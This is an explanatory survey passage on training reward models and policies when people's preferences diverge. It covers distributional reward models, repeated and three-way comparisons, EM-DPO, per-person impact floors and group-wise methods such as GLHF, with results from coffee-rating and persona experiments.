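*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) proposes a version of DPO for image generators that explicitly aims to "identify and suppress problematic minority samples". The method compares several versions of the model from the same training run and gives less weight to labels for which the model's predicted preference is uncertain or unstable. Part of the rationale is that most labels are correct and models tend to learn correctly labelled examples first. That is a reasonable basis for discounting a rater's preference for a blurry image that doesn't match the prompt, but it doesn't justify overriding a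 difference in taste.

Asking the same rater again would help separate the two cases, just as it would separate the lukewarm and divided populations. A developer could then give less weight to answers that raters change and full weight to answers they repeat, even when most other people disagree.

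## What is gained by modelling disagreement or knowing who answered?

Knowing more about raters and users can recover some of the average utility lost by using a single score, but collecting that information costs money and reduces their privacy. The cheapest remedy requires no new data and changes only what the reward model predicts.

### A distribution of scores from anonymous comparisons

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores to represent how much opinions of it vary. In the mean-and-variance version, the scores of response a follow a bell curve with mean m(a) and standard deviation s(a). If a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

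−log Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. The part inside the logarithm is the chance that a random score for a is higher than a random score for b. A categorical version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The fitted distributions also give a measure of how much hidden context matters in a dataset:

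r² = Var[m(a)] / (Var[m(a)] + average of s(a)²)

Here Var[m(a)] is the variance of the mean scores across responses. If r² is 1, the responses explain all the variation in scores. A lower r² means more of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models' input didn't indicate which instruction applied. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and only 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the conflict, but r² depends so much on the version that it is only useful for comparing datasets with the same version.

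The researchers also collected pairs of one safe and one unsafe response to prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the unsafe response higher, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. In the "cautious" rows, the models rank each response by the 1st percentile of its scores instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
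|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modelling the distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions ranked the unsafe response higher more often than the standard model did when they used the mean. The improvement came from ranking cautiously, which penalises responses that score well under one instruction and badly under the other. This rule is sensible for safety, but it would also penalise an answer that most people love and a few dislike.

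The A, B, C votes show why a distribution can't determine which response is best. A mean-and-variance model can fit all three win rates as closely as we like. It gives A a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and gives B and C means close to 0 and tiny standard deviations, with B just ahead of C. A ranks first by mean, but B ranks first by 1st percentile. Which choice is better depends on whether B is a good or a poor compromise, and we can't tell that from the votes or the fitted model.

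Zhang and colleagues later trained distributional models with a differently shaped distribution, using every annotator's label instead of the majority label. They found that standard reward models often strongly favoured one response even when annotators didn't. Skywork-Reward, a large public model, gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called ties, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed. The distributional models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues used them to find unfair questions in a benchmark scored by an automated judge. The judge consistently picked a winner even when people disagreed, so it marked models down for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification.

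Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that a bell curve has only one peak. If half of people love a response and half hate it, the curve is centred on a lukewarm score that nobody would give. The categorical version from 2023 doesn't have this problem. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can take any shape. When they compared the model's output with repeated human annotations, the distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more.

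But a more flexible shape can't add information that the training data lacks. One of their two models learns from detailed ratings on 19 attributes. The other learns from pairs of responses that come without scores, so the researchers give the preferred response a made-up score exactly one point above the other's. Because that gap is always the same, this model's scores can't show how strongly anyone preferred one response to the other.

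### What raters could add to a simple choice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each kind of answer can reveal. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick the short necklace answer. As before, the population might be lukewarm or divided. A third possibility is that 20 firmly prefer the short answer and the other 80 have no preference but must choose, so they split evenly between the two answers.

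To separate these cases, Saravanan and colleagues define a person's lean as their chance of picking the short answer minus their chance of picking the long one. The votes reveal the average lean, which is 0.2 in all three cases. They don't reveal τ, the variance of people's leans, or α, the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. With an average lean of L, any combination is possible as long as

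α ≤ 1 − |L| and τ ≤ 1 − α − L²

For a 60–40 vote, α could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96.

Asking the same people a question more than once reveals τ, which is twice the difbetween how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. In the lukewarm population, both rates are 48%, so τ is 0. In the divided population, different people disagree 48% of the time and the same person almost never changes their answer, so τ is 0.96. Letting people abstain reveals α. A developer needs both τ and α to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, tailor answers to different people, or ask for more information. In simulations, only the combination of repeated answers and abstentions reliably led to the right choice.

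Repeats don't divide raters neatly into reliable and unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each rater's scores in the PluriHarms dataset varied within a theme with how much they would vary at random. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from rater to rater, with no separate cluster of bad raters to remove.

A developer can also learn about hidden groups without asking anyone twice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that offering three responses instead of two can be enough. Suppose a response's value to a person is its length times that person's weight on length, and that short, medium and long answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1. In one population, half the people have a weight of 3 and half have −3. In another, everyone has a weight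 of 0. If each person compares only one pair of responses, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so no amount of such data can tell them apart.

Now let each person pick their favourite of the three, using the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half want long answers, half want short | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| Nobody cares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

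The medium answer gives the difference away, because people with strong preferences in either direction rarely choose it.

Fox and colleagues proved the general result in 2012 for economic models of consumer choice. A developer can recover the whole distribution of weights if infinitely many people each make one choice among at least three options. The proof assumes that values are a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, and that the options people see are unrelated to their preferences. It also rules out distributions with extremely heavy tails. As with repeated answers, the method can't distinguish someone with weak preferences from someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly.

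This remedy could be cheap because some developers may already have the data it needs. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked at least four responses at a time, and the response a contractor ranked first is their choice from the whole set. But there were only about 40 contractors, far too few to represent the public.

Chidambaram and colleagues use the choices to train a separate policy for each hidden type of rater, with a method called EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of the model and alternates between two steps:

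1. Estimate the probability that each rater belongs to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the rater's answers.
2. Retrain each policy on everyone's answers, weighted by those probabilities.

For example, suppose two equally common types of rater always want opposite things, and each picks its preferred response 76% of the time. If a rater gives three answers and all of them fit the first type, the probability that the rater belongs to that type is 97%, compared with 76% after one such answer.

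To test three-way choices, the researchers simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality predicted its preferences:

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
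| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the method recovered only a small part of the possible gain from knowing the true types. Some of the improvement may come from a choice among three options carrying more information than a choice between two.

### Working out the effect on each person

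If a developer has enough answers from each person to estimate their preferences separately, it can calculate who gains and who loses from a policy before deploying it. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this with an impact vector. For every question the model will face, they take the difference in features between the two possible answers and multiply it by the fraction of the time the model picks the first answer, minus one half. The average over all questions is the policy's impact. To calculate a person's gain compared with a model that flips a coin, they multiply the person's weight on each feature by the impact on that feature and add up the results.

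The gains depend on the model's parameters in a complicated way, but they are linear in the impact vector, and the possible impact vectors form a convex set with flat sides. A developer can therefore use linear optimisation to maximise the average gain, even with a minimum set for each person, such as a rule that nobody may do worse than under a coin flip. Adding these minimums is equivalent to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below theirs.

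The Pell Grant example shows that a floor can lower the average gain. Compared with a coin flip, always mentioning the grant gives each low-income student 0.25 and takes 0.01 from each high-income student, so the average gain is 0.042. If nobody may lose anything, the chatbot has to flip a coin, because every other policy hurts one group. A floor of −0.01 would allow it to mention the grant every time. But floors apply to a person's total across all questions. Suppose students ask a second question equally often, and all of them gain 0.02 from the better answer to it. The chatbot could then always mention the grant even with a floor of zero, because high-income students would gain more from the second question than they lose from the first.

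Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over language-model responses. Maximising average gain, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. Floors removed these losses, but the average gain fell as the floors rose. Most of this reduction was due to the few annotators whose preferences conflicted most with everyone else's.

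These effects are calculated from fitted preferences, which here depend on only 15 features. Ratings would measure the strength of preferences more directly if people used the scale in the same way. Measuring what happens to users afterwards could add information that neither ratings nor comparisons contain. For instance, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't say on a rating form how valuable information about it is, but a later survey could show whether they received the money.

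### Serving different groups different answers

The methods in earlier sections give everyone who enters the same prompt the same policy. In the divided necklace population, where each person's preferred answer is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0, the best such policy gives people an average of 0.6. A chatbot that knew which group each user belonged to could give everyone 1.

Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with user accounts already have some of this information from settings, custom instructions and memory. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), extends NLHF to a list of groups chosen in advance. These groups can overlap, so a developer can't simply run NLHF separately for each one. For example, a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups but can receive only one answer. Treating every combination as its own group could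 mean up to 2^K separate problems for K groups, with little data for most of them.

GLHF instead keeps one mix of responses and one weight for each group. It works through the users one at a time:

1. The current policy for a user is a weighted average of the mixes for that user's groups.
2. The user compares a response drawn from this policy with another chosen at random.
3. The algorithm shifts the mix of each of the user's groups towards the winner and away from the loser, within the KL limit. Groups whose mixes do better than the current policy gain weight.
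4. After the last user, the algorithm averages the policies from all the rounds.

With enough data, no fixed mix within the KL limit beats the final policy on average within any group. The argument that gives NLHF its bound of F then applies to every group at once, so each group's average utility is at least 1/F of what its own best fixed mix would give. No method can improve on F in the worst case, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want.

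When groups do predict preferences, the guarantee is much better. Suppose a group's best fixed mix averages 0.80, and giving each member their personal favourite would average 0.85. The group then loses at most F − 1 times the difference of 0.05. At β = log 99, where F is 2.34, it gets at least 0.733, so the ratio of 0.80 to the group's actual average is at most 1.09. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the ratio approaches 1.

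The amount of data needed is a serious limitation. For T comparisons and a group that makes up a share p of users, a rival's wins minus its losses, as a share of comparisons within the group, are at most

8√(RH / Tp) + 8RH / Tp

R is the number of responses minus one, and H grows slowly with the number of groups and the desired confidence. Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment had four coffees, six groups and about 3,000 training comparisons, and its smallest group made up 14% of people. At 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2.5 for that group, which is useless because the margin can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1, so that no rival wins more than 55% of the time, would take about 1.4 million comparisons, so the case for using GLHF on smaller datasets depends on experiments.

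### What the two experiments found

The first experiment used ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. The researchers set aside some respondents to choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home. The researchers used the ratings, which the algorithms were never given, to simulate one comparison per person and later to measure average utility among people who weren't in the training data.

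The second experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of human raters. The model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. One group again included everyone, and five others were defined by persona.

The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
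|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform mix | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, serving all four equally often was better for the worst-off group than running NLHF. NLHF raised the population's average utility but lowered utility for several of the smaller groups. GLHF avoided this, and the one-group version shows that the improvement came from knowing the groups rather than from other features of the algorithm. The uniform mix did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong, so it answered incorrectly a third of the time.

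GLHF changed the distribution of utility much more than the average. Across all the coffee drinkers, its distortion was 0.992, compared with 1.005 for NLHF. A value below 1 is possible because the benchmark is the best single mix for everyone. A developer who cares only about average utility would have gained little here from collecting people's age and gender.

The main results assume that people never make mistakes, which makes F infinite, so the guarantee sets no limit on distortion. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with β = 4, where F is 2.07. GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the sky answers, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF. These results are far better than the guarantee requires, and they show that GLHF's advantage doesn't depend on perfectly accurate votes.

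The way the researchers chose the groups probably made the advantage larger than usual. They picked the coffee groups by judgment, after looking at the data, and included three whose preferences ran against those of the population. For the sky answers, they used a fixed rule that selected the four groups that differed most from the population, plus a more typical one. The personas also made the task easier, because the prompts that produced the ratings included the same characteristics that defined the groups. Real people's tastes depend on much that isn't in their account settings. Both experiments involved choosing among a few fixed options, so they don't show whether GLHF works when a language model has to write the answers.

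### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training also uses groups, but aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chidambaram and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that learns several reward models and maximises the lowest reward. In the divided necklace population, a single max-min policy would give each answer half the time, and everyone would average 0.5. Always giving the short answer raises the overall average to 0.6, but 40% of people get 0.

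But the lowest reward depends on where each group's scale starts, which, as Shirali and colleagues showed, comparisons don't reveal.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the difference between the reward its own best policy would give it and the reward it gets, so adding a constant to all its rewards has no effect. Suppose one group values x two points above y, and another values y one point above x. Choosing x leaves the second group with a regret of 1, and choosing y leaves the first with a regret of 2, so x is the better single choice. But regret depends on how far apart each group's rewards are, so a group that answers more consistently can appear to have more at stake.

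They tested this on simulated raters based on polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret was 1.73 with their method, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking at random among the policies for the different types.

Group Robust Preference Optimization gives a policy each user's group label and minimises the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues point out that this can neglect the other groups. Suppose one group answers so inconsistently that its loss can't fall below 0.6, while another group's loss could fall to 0.2. Reducing the second group's loss below 0.6 wouldn't lower the largest loss, so the method may leave it there. GLHF compares each group's result with the best achievable for that group, so poor results for the other groups still count when one group's loss can't be reduced further.

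### Privacy, group definitions and shared decisions

Personalisation takes group-based methods further by giving each user answers that suit them. EM-DPO can produce a policy for each type of person, but the chatbot must then infer a new user's type. On the polling data, the separate policies had mixed results compared with ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain, the smallest group, and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but fell by 1.7 percentage points for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico.

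GLHF requires data on people's groups both during training and when answering. The college-admissions chatbot would have to know or guess which students are poor, and after a wrong guess, it might not mention the grant to someone who needs it. Mentioning the grant to everyone leaves the other students only 0.02 worse off each and requires no personal data. Personal information is more valuable when each answer suits one group and is useless to the other, as in the divided necklace population. Even then, the chatbot could ask whether the user wants a short answer.

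Someone also has to choose the groups. GLHF's guarantee covers only the groups on the list, so people whose shared needs don't match any of them are protected only as members of larger groups. Adding groups by itself requires little extra data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number, but a group one-tenth the size requires ten times as many comparisons overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their weights and floors also give power to whoever sets them. They add that ordinary RLHF already gives some people more weight than others through the choice of who labels the data, but less visibly.

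Tailoring answers to a group can also be the wrong goal, because the group may prefer a false answer. GLHF uses only people's choices, so it would learn to give that group the false answer. The experiment doesn't show this, because the two false answers about the sky were rarely anyone's favourite.

Some decisions can't be tailored to each user because they affect other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues also studied preferences about who should receive a donated kidney. Knowing who holds which view would help a hospital see who objects to a proposed rule and how strongly. But each kidney can go to only one patient, so the hospital would still have to choose one rule for everyone.
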